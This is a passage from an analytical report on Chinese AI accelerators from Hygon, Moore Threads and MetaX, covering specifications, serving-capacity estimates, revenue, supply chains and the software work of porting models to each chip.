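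| Chip | What it connects | Published figures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 switch | Processors, accelerators and network cards in a server | 104 lanes | Broadcom's high-end switches |
| Scale-up switch | Several accelerators and processors as one closely linked group | None | Nvidia's NVLink and NVSwitch |
| ScaleFabric 400G | One server to the network | 400 gigabits/s, delay of 0.93 microseconds | Nvidia's InfiniBand NDR |
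| ScaleFabric 400/800G switch | Many servers to each other | 80 ports of 400 gigabits/s, delay of 0.26 microseconds | Nvidia's InfiniBand NDR |

The ScaleFabric figures are good enough for decode. With one network card and one switch in the path, the 120 exchanges per token in the earlier example add about 0.14 milliseconds of delay, which hardly matters in a step of 30 or 40 milliseconds. For 107 users, each of sixteen chips sends about 45 megabytes per step, which takes only 0.9 milliseconds at 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second if every accelerator has its own port. Software will add to both times.

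Prefill puts a much heavier load on the network. Each chip must send about 11 GB for the 27,000-token prompt, which takes 0.23 seconds at 50 GB a second. That is longer than the arithmetic takes at 8 bits and about two-thirds as long as the arithmetic takes at 16 bits. The scale-up switch matters most here, but it has no published figures. At NVLink's speed, the transfer would take about 13 milliseconds.

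Hygon also wants its server processors to work closely with other companies' accelerators. In September 2025 it published the specification for HSL, a link between its processors and accelerators of any make. Server builders could use it to combine a Hygon processor with, say, a MetaX GPU, which would help Hygon sell processors even to buyers who don't choose its DCUs.

Hygon was already shipping the new server processors in June, while the accelerator and network chips were to enter mass production soon, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Китайська Hygon анонсувала 128-ядерний процесор C86 із підтримкою SMT4*. Mujtaba expects production of the whole set to begin between 2026 and 2027.

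### From a public cloud to a 100,000-card cluster

In August 2026 the cloud provider UCloud began offering servers with Tianxi accelerators to the public. TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026) relays a report that this was the first large-scale public-cloud deployment of the series. UCloud and Hygon have not disclosed how many chips the deployment uses or which services run on them, so it is unclear whether anyone can use a frontier-scale model there.

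Hygon's established customers are mostly public bodies and large companies, which get its chips through server makers. Hygon says its DCUs are used by China's tax administration, its customs service, several state-owned banks, the three big telecoms operators and some internet companies.

In March 2026 Hygon announced that its DCUs would be used in tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, of serving a model on several makes of chip together. The laboratory's DeepLink platform divides the work among the chips and also supports Huawei's Ascend and chips from MetaX, T-Head and Biren. An operator might give prefill to the chips with the strongest arithmetic and decode to those with the most memory bandwidth. The KV cache would then have to move between different makes of chip in a form that both can use. ServerNews reports the plan but no results, so the plan is not yet evidence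 that mixed-chip serving works at a useful speed.

By far the largest known installation is the Sugon 8000, also called Dengfeng, which the server and supercomputer maker Sugon brought online in July 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *China launches domestically developed 100,000-card AI computing cluster* that it has 100,000 accelerator cards and that, according to Sugon, every key component relies on domestic technology. Zhang does not name the accelerator, but the physics researchers ran their simulation on this system after moving it to the BW1000.

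If all 100,000 cards are BW1000s, the cluster could hold more than 4,100 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each on 24 cards, along with about 445,000 simultaneous conversations. That is more than twice what Baidu's 30,000 P800s could hold. But only part of the cluster is likely to serve language models at any one time, because Sugon built it for scientific computing and training as well as inference. The 300 or more applications already optimised for it include some for materials research and robotics.

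### How much of the revenue comes from accelerators?

Hygon's revenue grew 57% in 2025 to 14.38 billion yuan, more than twice Cambricon's. Hygon reports almost all of it as a single product line, "high-end processors", which combines server processors and DCUs. It does not disclose the split, so its revenue, unlike Cambricon's, cannot be converted into a number of accelerators.

The later figures have the same problem. DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%* reports that Hygon's revenue grew 66.5% in the first half of 2026, which puts it at about 9.1 billion yuan. This was near the top of the forecast that Cao (2026) reported in July in *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*.

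Hygon's research spending suggests that processors are still its larger business. Of the 4.09 billion yuan it spent on its main development projects in 2025, 70% went to server processors, 17% went to accelerators, and the rest was shared between them. This is only a rough guide to sales, since a company may spend most on the products it hopes to improve.

Profit margins suggest that the accelerators' share is rising. Hygon's gross margin was 55.6% in the first quarter of 2026, down 5.6 points from a year earlier. *业绩符合此前预告，CPU+DCU 双芯战略驱动高增* (2026), a broker's note, attributes the fall to a larger share of DCUs, which earn lower margins, though this is the analysts' inference. Hygon attributed a similar fall in 2025 to more expensive materials and a shortage of packaging capacity. Both explanations may well be true.

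One customer bought 8.15 billion yuan's worth of chips in 2025, or 57% of Hygon's sales. Hygon describes it as a related party whose purchases rose because of a special project. The customer is probably Sugon, which builds servers and owns 27.96% of Hygon, according to 何 (2026), in *一季度预计高速增长，CPU+DCU 双轮驱动公司成长*. The special project may have been the 100,000-card cluster. At the 60,000 yuan Cambricon gets per chip, those cards would cost 6 billion yuan, though Hygon may charge less and some of the sales would fall in 2026. If this is right, accelerators made up a large part of Hygon's 2025 revenue, but much of that came from one project for its main shareholder. Hygon and Sugon planned to merge but called it off in December 2025, so Sugon remains a separate customer.

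### The Entity List and the unnamed manufacturers

Hygon pays other companies to make, package and test its chips, and its annual report does not name them. *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an unsigned database, lists SMIC as the current manufacturer and TSMC for older parts. This is weak evidence, but SMIC is the most likely manufacturer because Hygon has been on the Entity List for more than seven years, and the American rules of January 2025 make it even harder for TSMC to produce an advanced accelerator for a Chinese designer.

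The listing has affected Hygon's access to chip-design software as well as its manufacturing. By 2022 the company had failed to renew its licences with some software suppliers, and it still warns that replacing a supplier would be costly. It says it has since built a fully Chinese supply chain for packaging. Sugon's claim of domestic technology could refer only to the accelerators' design and not to their HBM2e memory. If the cluster consists of BW1000s with four 16 GB stacks each, it contains 400,000 stacks of HBM2e, which Korean companies have mostly supplied.

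Hygon's inventory looks healthier than Cambricon's. At the end of 2025 it was 6.41 billion yuan, or a little under nine months of sales at the last quarter's pace, against more than 21 months for Cambricon in September 2026. But a shortage of HBM can still hold up Hygon's accelerators without stopping most of its business, because its server processors use ordinary memory modules. Hygon also doesn't have the same reason as Cambricon to put every available wafer into accelerators. If both kinds of chip come from the same SMIC lines and accelerators earn the lower margin, Hygon may make more money by using scarce wafers for processors.

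## Moore Threads: from graphics cards to the S5000

Of the six suppliers, only Moore Threads started out making graphics cards for games. Zhang Jianzhong, who had worked at Nvidia for more than 14 years, founded it in 2020 with several other Nvidia engineers. According to HK01's *A股上市首日飆4倍、「中國版英偉達」 摩爾線程擬來港掛牌* (2026), the company relied mainly on graphics chips before it turned to accelerators for language models. Its annual report for 2025 attributes 97% of the year's revenue to data-centre products and less than 2% to graphics cards, laptops and other devices.

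Moore Threads publishes the memory bandwidth of its flagship accelerator, the MTT S5000. This makes the S5000's decode limit easier to calculate than those of chips from T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, which do not publish their bandwidth.

### About half an H100

Moore Threads calls its chips "full-function" GPUs because one design handles AI arithmetic, 3D graphics, physical simulation and video. The graphics units take up silicon that a pure AI chip could use for matrix arithmetic. Data-centre work also needs far more memory and faster links than games do, and here the cards have changed most. The product pages *MTT S80* and *MTT S4000* give the figures for the two older cards:

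| | MTT S80 | MTT S4000 | MTT S5000 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Games | Data centres | Data centres | Data centres |
| Memory | 16 GB | 48 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 448 GB/s | 768 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Bandwidth between cards | – | 240 GB/s | About 800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The S5000 handles number formats from 8 to 64 bits and has a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second, almost certainly at 8 bits. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026), a white paper on serving, calculates income per unit of computing power from a peak of 500 trillion per card, which fits 16-bit arithmetic. So the S5000 has about half the H100's peak arithmetic speed. It also has about half the memory bandwidth and the same amount of memory.

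An S5000 takes 50 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so each user gets at most about 20 tokens a second when a server's memory is full. Three eight-card servers could hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example along with 184 conversations of 5 GB each, and produce at most about 3,700 tokens a second. That is over a third more than the estimate for the same number of Hygon's BW1000s.

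The fast links connect only the eight cards in a server. In the white paper's reference design, servers exchange data over a 400-gigabit network with enough switch ports for each card to have one. If sixteen cards in two servers process the 27,000-token prompt from the earlier example, about half the traffic has to cross that network. Sending it takes roughly 0.11 seconds, as long as the arithmetic takes at the cards' peak speed. Moore Threads has announced a supernode, the C256, but has so far presented it only as a planned design.

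### Two sets of serving results

Moore Threads took part in both published tests of large models on the S5000. It ran the first with SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI infrastructure company, using the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Xu's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* reports the results, and Moore Threads' *MTT S5000* product page gives the conditions. For the second test, reported in the August 2026 white paper, Moore Threads used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Both tests used 48 cards, apparently 16 for prefill and 32 for decode in each.

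| | R1, prefill | R1, decode | GLM-5.2, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 4,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens, with answers of 2,000 | 64,000 to 400,000 tokens, 90% already in cache |
| Time limit | 4 seconds to first token, on average | 100 ms per token, on average | 6 seconds to first token, median |
| Tokens per second per card | Over 4,000 | Over 1,000 | 11,990, falling to 5,526 for the longest prompts |

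The GLM-5.2 figures look much better than those for R1 because they include tokens whose keys and values were already in the cache. Each card processed only a tenth of its total, or about 1,200 tokens a second for the shortest prompts and 550 for the longest. Long prompts also require more arithmetic per token, since the model compares each new token with more earlier ones.

The R1 decode result is well below the limit set by memory bandwidth. If the cards took the full 100 milliseconds per token, each was serving about 100 users. When 32 cards share R1's weights evenly, each holds about 21 GB, which takes 13 milliseconds to read. Even reading all 80 GB of a card's memory takes only 50 milliseconds, so 100 users could receive 2,000 tokens a second from each card. The true limit is probably higher, because the conversations were short and probably left much of the memory empty. The test also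 used multi-token prediction, which can produce more than one token per pass through the model.

Arithmetic was not the obstacle either, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token. At peak speed, the arithmetic for one step with 100 users takes about 7 milliseconds. Much of the remaining time probably went to exchanging data between cards and to software overhead, which better software could reduce.

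A service for long conversations would reach the memory limit much sooner. Once R1's weights are loaded, each card has room for only 11 conversations of 5 GB each. Because the card must read its full memory to generate one token for each of the 11 users, it can produce at most 220 tokens a second in total, before any gain from multi-token prediction. The figure of 1,000 is therefore a poor guide to how the S5000 would serve agents with long histories.

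In the white paper, Moore Threads proposes using S5000s for prefill and an unnamed GPU with high memory bandwidth for decode. The second chip runs CUDA, so it is presumably Nvidia's. Moore Threads has an interest in selling S5000s for both jobs, so its recommendation is good evidence that the card is weaker at decode than at prefill. The GLM-5.2 test used S5000s for both jobs, so it does not show how well the combination works.

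If the combination works, a Chinese operator could make a small supply of Nvidia chips go further. The white paper cites a measurement by researchers at the University of Michigan, Stanford and elsewhere in which coding agents took in about 154 tokens for every token they produced. The white paper's reference design has twelve S5000 servers and one server with the other GPU.

Moore Threads also claims on the product page that the S5000 handles prefill for 16,000-token prompts 2.5 times as fast as a "leading international flagship". The H100 has about twice the S5000's peak arithmetic throughput, so the comparison is probably with the weaker H20. The page's footnotes include a baseline with exactly the H20's figures.

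### How MUSA imitates CUDA

MUSA is Moore Threads' programming platform, and its commands closely follow CUDA's. For example, a program reserves memory with cudaMalloc on an Nvidia chip and with musaMalloc on an S5000. A tool called MUSIFY converts these commands automatically. MUSA also has counterparts to Nvidia's main libraries, including muBLAS for matrix arithmetic, muDNN for the standard operations of neural networks and MCCL for moving data between cards.

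A plugin called torch_musa connects PyTorch to these libraries. Because MUSA is similar to CUDA, Moore Threads can convert much of PyTorch's own CUDA code automatically. The company says MUSIFY shortens weeks of work to hours and makes moving to its cards almost free.

That is most plausible for programs that use standard operations. MUSA is compatible with CUDA's source code, but developers still have to convert and recompile their programs. As with Hygon's chips, they also have to replace libraries they have only in compiled form and may have to rewrite code tuned to Nvidia's hardware.

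New model designs need more work. In February 2026 Moore Threads announced that it had adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5 for training and inference on the S5000. To suit the model's mixed design, its engineers had to improve how muDNN processed long inputs, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads completes full adaptation of Qwen3.5 model* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 apparently required new code for its unusual way of using earlier tokens and for distributing tokens among its 896 experts, according to 0dev's *Moore Threads adapts MTT S5000 GPU to Moonshot AI's 2.8T*, on an obscure website. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs at least 35 S5000s. 0dev's article gives no speed, so it is weak evidence that anyone could serve the model commercially on these cards.

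Global Times (2026) reports that MUSA supports more than 800,000 developers. This is the company's own count, and it probably includes many people who have never written a program for an S5000. The annual report gives a total of over 450,000 "developers and learners", gathered through an online academy that offers free courses. Xu puts the number of CUDA developers at roughly five million. If the 800,000 figure were comparable, MUSA would already have 16% as many developers as CUDA, which is hard to believe when so few of the company's data-centre cards are in use. One business partner Xu interviewed said that Chinese GPUs were still roughly one to two generations behind in performance and software, though already good value for much inference work.

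### KUAE clusters and the Huagang chips

Moore Threads sells complete clusters, including cards, servers, networking and management software, under the name KUAE. Its first cluster of 10,000 S5000s is in service. The company says that in training, the cluster achieved 60% of its peak arithmetic on models that use all their parameters for each token, and 40% on mixture-of-experts models. Moore Threads also trained a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 cards and compared the run with one on foreign chips. Over the first 30,000 steps, the model's error differed by 0.6% between the two runs. This suggests that the cards calculate reliably on a large scale, but the test was not a complete training run.

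For serving, 10,000 S5000s could hold 416 copies of the trillion-parameter model, each on 24 cards, and about 77,000 conversations in total, at 5 GB each. By June 2026 Moore Threads had delivered KUAE clusters in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou, according to UDN's *「陸版輝達」摩爾線程營收年增147.42% 擬赴港上市* (2026).

Moore Threads has little time left to produce its next generation of chips on schedule. In December 2025 it presented a new chip design, Huagang, along with plans for an AI chip called Huashan and a graphics chip called Lushan. KrASIA (2026) reported that the company planned to start mass production of both in 2026. The company's annual report, published in April, still listed them as in development, and in late October ITHome (2026) described Huagang as a continuing research project. Moore Threads could still start production in December, but volume sales before 2027 are very unlikely.

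The company promises 50% more computing power per unit of chip area and ten times the energy efficiency. It has not given Huashan's memory capacity or bandwidth, so these figures are little help in estimating decode performance. Huagang adds 4-bit arithmetic, and if the efficiency claim compares 4-bit work on the new chip with higher-precision work on the old one, the gain at equal precision would be much smaller.

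Moore Threads has other chips in development. In 2025 it spent 188 million yuan on Pinghu 1S, a chip for training and inference whose name suggests a revision of the S5000's design. It also began work on a cheaper inference chip, but spent only 13 million yuan on it that year, so it is probably still far from production.

### Paying early for scarce parts

The US government put Moore Threads on the Entity List in October 2023. The company says the listing restricts its purchases of American materials, technology and design tools, and that changing suppliers may raise its costs. Moore Threads has no factories of its own. SMIC is the most likely maker of the S5000's processor, and of the chips sold by Cambricon and Hygon, two companies also on the list. KrASIA reports that SMIC can now supply 7-nanometre AI chips steadily and makes them for several Chinese companies.

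Moore Threads' accounts suggest that it has been getting enough parts to grow, but paying a lot for them. Its revenue rose from 738 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026 to 998 million in the second and 1.55 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure was nearly 19 times that of a year earlier, mostly because revenue in that quarter of 2025 was only 83 million. Revenue can vary a lot from quarter to quarter at a company that sells a few large clusters, but Moore Threads' sales rose 56% between the second and third quarters, when shortages of manufacturing capacity and memory were holding back Cambricon.

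Over the first nine months, Moore Threads had revenue of 3.29 billion yuan, but its operations used 3.31 billion more cash than they brought in. The company attributes this to expanding production and stockpiling parts. It says in its annual report that it has to order early and pay suppliers part of the price in advance. Inventory reached 3.55 billion yuan at the end of June, up 166% in six months and equal to more than four quarters of sales at the third quarter's pace.

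Moore Threads' gross margin was 53.7% in the first nine months of the year, about eight percentage points lower than a year earlier, and about 50% in the third quarter. The company blamed the first-half decline on material prices, according to UDN's *陸製GPU第一股摩爾線程傳申請在港上市 要募資10億美元* (2026). Báo Mới's *Các nhà sản xuất chip AI Trung Quốc lần đầu báo có lãi* (2026) also points to the stockpile of expensive components, at a time when the price of high-bandwidth memory has risen sharply.

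Much of the money for these purchases came from the company's Shanghai listing in December 2025, which raised 8 billion yuan. At the spending rate of the first nine months of 2026, that sum would last about 22 months. Moore Threads has since filed confidentially for a second listing in Hong Kong to raise at least $1 billion, according to etnet's *《Ａ股焦點》摩爾線程傳保密遞表申港IPO，股價跌逾3%* (2026).

### How many cards does it sell?

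The best evidence on price is a KUAE order from March 2026 worth 660 million yuan. TrendForce describes KUAE as a 10,000-GPU system, but it is unclear whether this order was for all 10,000. The buyer paid 66,000 yuan per card if it was, or 132,000 yuan if it was for 5,000, including a share of the servers and network. Cards sold without servers would bring in less, perhaps 40,000 yuan each.

These estimates assume that data-centre products still account for 97% of revenue and that the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third:

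| Revenue per card | Cards in first nine months of 2026 | Cards in full year |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 yuan | 80,000 | 117,000 |
| 66,000 yuan | 48,000 | 71,000 |
| 132,000 yuan | 24,000 | 36,000 |

A total between 36,000 and 71,000 cards seems most likely. If each card sold for 66,000 yuan at a 50% margin, Moore Threads would have only 33,000 yuan to pay for the card's processor, memory and share of a server, which is very little at current memory prices. Some revenue comes from older cards, including one for cloud desktops, so the number of S5000s is probably lower than the total.

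Even 117,000 cards would be about half the number implied by Cambricon's 2026 revenue target. TrendForce expects China to receive 5 million high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), so Moore Threads' share is probably between 0.7 and 1.4%. Sales could rise quickly in 2027 if the June inventory contains matching sets of processors and memory. At a cost of 33,000 yuan per card, that inventory would be enough for about 108,000 cards, or half as many at twice the cost.

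## MetaX: the C600 and the attempt at an all-Chinese supply chain

Former AMD executives founded MetaX in Shanghai in September 2020. MetaX markets its current accelerator, the C600, as the first high-performance GPU from an entirely Chinese supply chain. The chip's memory is the main reason to doubt this claim. If it were true, American export controls could do little to limit how many C600s MetaX makes.

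### From the C500 to the C600

MetaX began work on the C600 in February 2024, the same month its predecessor, the C500, entered mass production. The C series brought in 98% of MetaX's revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to the company's draft prospectus of June 2025. MetaX showed the C600 in July 2025 but was still testing its functions that October, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Made in China! Muxi presents the Xiyun C600 general-purpose GPU* (2025). Series production began in May 2026, and in June MetaX said it was selling the chip in volume.

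The C600 has 144 GB of HBM3e, slightly more than the 141 GB of Nvidia's H200, and MetaX can link up to 64 of the cards, according to *Больше, чем у Nvidia H200* (2026). A group of 64 has 9,216 GB, the same as Alibaba's M890 supernode. The available specifications don't include memory bandwidth. Morgan Stanley's *China's AI Accelerators*, a report to investors from April 2026, estimates much of the rest:

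| | C500 | C600 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | One die of 800 mm² | Two dies of 700 mm² each |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 240 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | No 8-bit figure | 600 trillion |
| Power | 350 W | 450 W |
| Price | 50,000 yuan | 65,000 yuan |

The C600's peak speed at 8 bits would be about 30% of the H100's. Sixteen C600s would need at least 0.18 seconds to process the 27,000-token prompt in the earlier example.

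The C600 has 75% more silicon than the C500 but can do only 25% more 16-bit arithmetic, probably because of its manufacturing process. Morgan Stanley reports that SMIC makes MetaX's latest chips on N+1, an older process that the bank classes as 12-nanometre. MetaX therefore doesn't have to compete with Cambricon for wafers made on the newer N+2 process. Morgan Stanley describes N+1 yields as relatively stable, but in its cost model it assumes that only 45% of C600 dies work, against 70% for the C500. At a 45% yield, a wafer provides enough working dies for about 17 C600s.

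Morgan Stanley also estimates that a C600 running DeepSeek-R1 produces 1,071 tokens a second, about twice as many as a C500 and slightly more than Nvidia's H20. These estimates come from a model based mostly on hardware specifications. The bank lists a batch size of one, which can't be right, because an H200 can read R1's 37 billion active parameters only about 130 times a second, far too few for the 5,899 tokens a second the bank estimates for it. The estimates may help to rank the chips, but they don't show how fast a C600 answers a user.

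### Which parts are Chinese

When MetaX calls the supply chain domestic, it is referring to design, manufacturing, packaging and testing. TMTPost's *China GPU Maker Metax Shares Surge 700% on Debut* and the Chinese news site Huanqiu both list these four stages, and neither list includes memory.

| Part | Supplier | Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture and instruction set | MetaX | Yes |
| Design software and some interface designs | Partly foreign companies, as of June 2025 | Only in part |
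| Processor dies | SMIC, according to Morgan Stanley | Yes |
| Packaging and testing | Not named | Yes, according to MetaX |
| HBM3e | Not named | Almost certainly not |

MetaX acknowledges in its prospectus that its HBM comes mainly from foreign producers and that American policy restricts its supply of HBM and advanced wafers. Chinese HBM3e arrived too late for the first C600s. According to Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips*, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had only just begun trial production of it in August 2026, three months after the C600 went into series production. The C600s sold so far must therefore contain foreign memory, which MetaX either stockpiled or bought through intermediaries.

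Memory is also the most expensive part. In Morgan Stanley's April cost model, a C600 costs about $3,300 to manufacture. Foreign memory accounts for 60% of that, packaging and testing for 24%, and the two processor dies for only 16%.

The domestic part of the claim is more credible for the processor. MetaX's prospectus identifies most of its main suppliers only by letter. "Company D" sold it 398 million yuan's worth of wafers and processing in 2024, but was no longer among its five largest suppliers in the first quarter of 2025. "Company C", which also supplies wafers, appeared on the list instead, with sales of 15 million yuan. The United States tightened its rules for foreign foundries in January 2025, so MetaX may have been moving from a foreign foundry to SMIC, though three months of purchases are thin evidence.

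"Company A" supplied HBM throughout, and its share of MetaX's purchases rose from 30% in 2024 to 46% in the first quarter of 2025. MetaX says it built up strategic stocks in 2024 because of geopolitical tension. By March 2025 it had also paid suppliers 1.1 billion yuan in advance, more than its 2024 revenue. It warns investors that it may receive some of those goods late or not at all.

### MXMACA and the 6,000 CUDA applications

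MetaX's software platform, MXMACA, follows CUDA closely, as Moore Threads' MUSA does. MetaX argues in its prospectus that a new platform needs many years to attract developers, so a Chinese GPU company should build its own software but keep it compatible with CUDA. Compatibility also lets MetaX use open-source code written for Nvidia's chips.

MetaX says that MXMACA supports more than 6,000 CUDA applications. Like Cambricon's and Hygon's lists of models, this figure doesn't show how fast the software runs, and it is unclear how many of the applications involve language models. Morgan Stanley considers MetaX's CUDA compatibility relatively strong for a Chinese supplier. It reports steady progress in the compiler and in PyTorch support, but finds the software less mature and stable than that of the global leaders. Harold, in *China's GPU hopefuls hit the public markets with big multiples*,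 also places MetaX behind Nvidia in software and high-end performance.

By mid-2025 a customer or partner had fully pretrained a mixture-of-experts model with 128 billion parameters on MetaX chips. This is good evidence that the chips and software can run for long periods without serious errors. But the model was only about an eighth of frontier scale, and the result predates the C600.

### Government and regional computing centres

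MetaX sells mostly to government-backed and corporate computing centres, often through distributors and server makers. By March 2025 it had sold more than 25,000 GPUs and delivered nine clusters, in places including Beijing, Changsha and Hong Kong. By the end of that year it had sold more than 55,000, and its chips were in more than ten clusters run by national bodies and telecoms operators. Bernstein Research estimated that MetaX had about 1% of China's AI-chip market in 2024 (Xu, *China's MetaX debuts as homegrown GPU makers rush to market*).

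These buyers care more than cloud companies about a secure domestic supply, and Morgan Stanley says their orders tend to earn higher margins. They can also be slow to pay. At the end of 2024, customers owed MetaX 479 million yuan, or 65% of that year's revenue.

There seem to be no public figures for how heavily regional centres use their MetaX chips. The nearest evidence concerns Chaoxun Communications, a distributor that provided 40% of MetaX's revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Zhitong Finance (2025) reports that by the end of December Chaoxun had ordered 8,841 GPUs but received only 4,411, about half. It planned to collect the rest as machine rooms and other conditions became ready.

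This shows that the centres were slow to open, not that installed chips sat idle. MetaX's sales figures should not include the undelivered chips. But Chaoxun's experience suggests that a regional project can take a long time to start operating after it is announced, and that the operator then has to find users. The 55,000 chips are therefore an upper limit on what MetaX had added to China's serving capacity by the end of 2025.

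### JD.com's order

JD.com, an online retailer with its own cloud business, has ordered about 20,000 C600As, a version of the C600, according to Báo Mới. At the price Morgan Stanley gave in April, the order would be worth 1.3 billion yuan, about four-fifths of MetaX's 2025 revenue.

Morgan Stanley does not take the JD.com order as proof that large cloud companies will adopt the chip widely. Its April report suggests this is because the biggest cloud companies, which choose chips mainly by cost per token, also want mature software and a supplier that will tune its product with them for years, as Cambricon did with ByteDance. In April, MetaX had no secured orders from major cloud companies, while Cambricon and another Shanghai designer, Iluvatar CoreX, did.

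JD.com's cloud division also plans a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs, according to TechNode (2026). That is five times as many chips as it has ordered from MetaX.

### What 20,000 chips could serve

If the C600A has the C600's full 144 GB, sixteen of them hold 2,304 GB. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter leaves 1,304 GB, enough for 260 conversations of 5 GB each, against 107 on the 96 GB chips in the original example. JD.com's order would make 1,250 such groups. For a larger model, the number of conversations depends heavily on how many chips share each copy:

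| Model | Bytes per parameter | Chips per copy | Copies | Conversations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 1 | 16 | 1,250 | 325,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | ½ | 16 | 1,250 | 225,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | 1 | 24 | 833 | 109,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | 1 | 64 | 312 | 400,000 |

If each group of 24 chips held one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the weights would fill about 80% of the chips' memory. With groups of 64, they would fill about 30%, so the same 20,000 chips could hold nearly four times as many conversations. MetaX's 64-card links could therefore matter more to JD.com than any increase in the chip's peak arithmetic speed, if JD.com buys servers with those links.

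The speed depends on the missing bandwidth figure. If the C600 reads 2 TB a second, as in the original example, each user of the full trillion-parameter service gets at most 14 tokens a second, and the 20,000 chips produce about 4.5 million tokens a second in total. If it matches the H200's 4.8 TB a second, the limits rise to 33 tokens per user and 10.9 million in total. Processing prompts would reduce both figures.

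Even with these uncertainties, the order is large enough for a substantial commercial service. A memory shortage might mean the C600A has less memory than the C600. If so, the number of conversations would fall by a larger percentage than the memory, because the model's weights would still take up the same space.

### A small profit and expensive memory

MetaX's revenue reached 1.50 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 367% from a year earlier and close to Moore Threads' 1.55 billion. Analysts had expected revenue of 1.07 billion yuan and a loss, according to *MetaX Integrated Circuits öffnete die Bücher zum abgelaufenen Quartal*, but MetaX made a profit of 26.5 million yuan. It had lost 98.8 million yuan in the first quarter, according to Telepolis.pl's *Chińczycy nie czekają na USA. Własne układy sprzedają się coraz lepiej*.

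MetaX does not appear to have published a chip count for 2026, but its earlier sales can be used to estimate one. It sold about 30,000 GPUs in the last nine months of 2025 for 1.32 billion yuan, or about 44,000 yuan each. At that price, its third-quarter 2026 revenue would represent about 34,000 chips, or about 23,000 if the average price were 65,000 yuan.

The profit may not last. Báo Mới reports that Morgan Stanley has cut its forecasts of MetaX's gross margin for 2027 and 2028. MetaX has raised the C600's price, but the bank expects memory costs to rise faster than the company can pass them on, because its orders from leading cloud companies are still small.

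The bank's April cost model used memory prices from before the shortage. At the grey-market prices it has found since, the memory for one C600 would cost more than $16,000, while the whole chip sold for about $9,300 in April. MetaX could not have made a profit if it had paid those prices for most of its memory, so it is probably still using cheaper stock. Caixin Global (2026) reports that MetaX's inventory rose significantly at the end of 2025. Once that memory runs out, MetaX will need a cheaper source or much higher prices.

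### The C700

MetaX has budgeted 2.04 billion yuan for its next chip, the C700, one and a half times the C600's budget. It promises large gains in compute, memory and interconnect but has given few details. The C600 already uses two large dies, so a much faster successor probably needs either more silicon or a denser process. If MetaX chooses N+2, it will have to compete for wafers that the C600 doesn't need.

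According to TrendForce, MetaX planned to begin pilot testing of the C700 in the second quarter of 2026. The C600 took about seven months from functional testing to series production. At that pace, a C700 on schedule could have reached series production around the start of 2027. Morgan Stanley now expects large shipments may not begin until late 2027. Alibaba's V900 and Baidu's M300 will already be on sale by then if their makers keep to schedule.

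## Software: getting a new model to run on six different chips

The speeds calculated so far from memory bandwidth and peak arithmetic are upper limits. A chip comes near them only after engineers have adapted the model to it, which is called porting. Tuning made one model up to 2.6 times as fast on Hygon's K100AI and another about six times as fast on Baidu's P800, so a poor port can reduce speed more than a weak chip does. Each of the six suppliers has its own software, so engineers have to repeat much of the work for each.

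### From a file of weights to a working service

A published model normally comes as weights plus a small configuration file, which names the model's architecture and gives its dimensions. The name refers to separate code, usually in PyTorch, that sets out the calculations in order. Engineers call each type of calculation an operator. Matrix multiplication is one, and attention, which compares the newest token with earlier ones, is another. Each operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries out the calculation on a particular chip.

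The supplier's library covers the common operators. Engineers often write the kernels for attention and expert routing by hand, because these differ most from model to model. They have to split the data into pieces that fit in the chip's small on-chip memory, and fetch the next piece while the arithmetic units work on the current one. A compiler can handle simpler cases and merge several operators into one kernel. Many systems also record a whole decode step as a fixed sequence of kernels, which the chip replays without waiting for the server's CPU to start each one.

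When a model is split over several chips, a communication library moves data between them. Splitting the model also changes the shapes of the matrices each chip handles, so a kernel that works on one chip can fail on eight, according to *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*.

All these parts have to fit into an inference framework such as vLLM or SGLang, which batches requests and manages the KV caches. vLLM used to include the code for every make of chip in its main program. Maintaining that code took a lot of work and there were too few volunteers, so vLLM now lets chip makers supply plug-ins. A plug-in describes the hardware and contains the chip's own code for controlling the processors, running the model, computing attention and exchanging data.

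The manual for vLLM-Kunlun, the plug-in for Kunlunxin's P800, rates the effort of adding a model from one star to four. A model that vLLM already supports gets one star. The engineer copies its code and replaces the components that call CUDA kernels, mainly attention, activation functions and the step that picks the next token. Ordinary matrix layers work unchanged. A completely new architecture gets three stars, and a model that also handles images gets four. In each case the engineer must match the weight names in the file to those in the code, then test the model on one card before running it as a service.

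Number formats add more work. The P800 plug-in only partly supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which several Chinese developers use to publish their models, and 8-bit integers are the recommended alternative. Baidu's developers converted GLM-5 to 8-bit integers before serving it on eight P800s, according to BestHub's *Deploying GLM-5 on Baidu Kunlun P800 XPU with vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin*. A bug doubles the memory that models need in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and the plug-in has to reorder the weights of 4-bit models.

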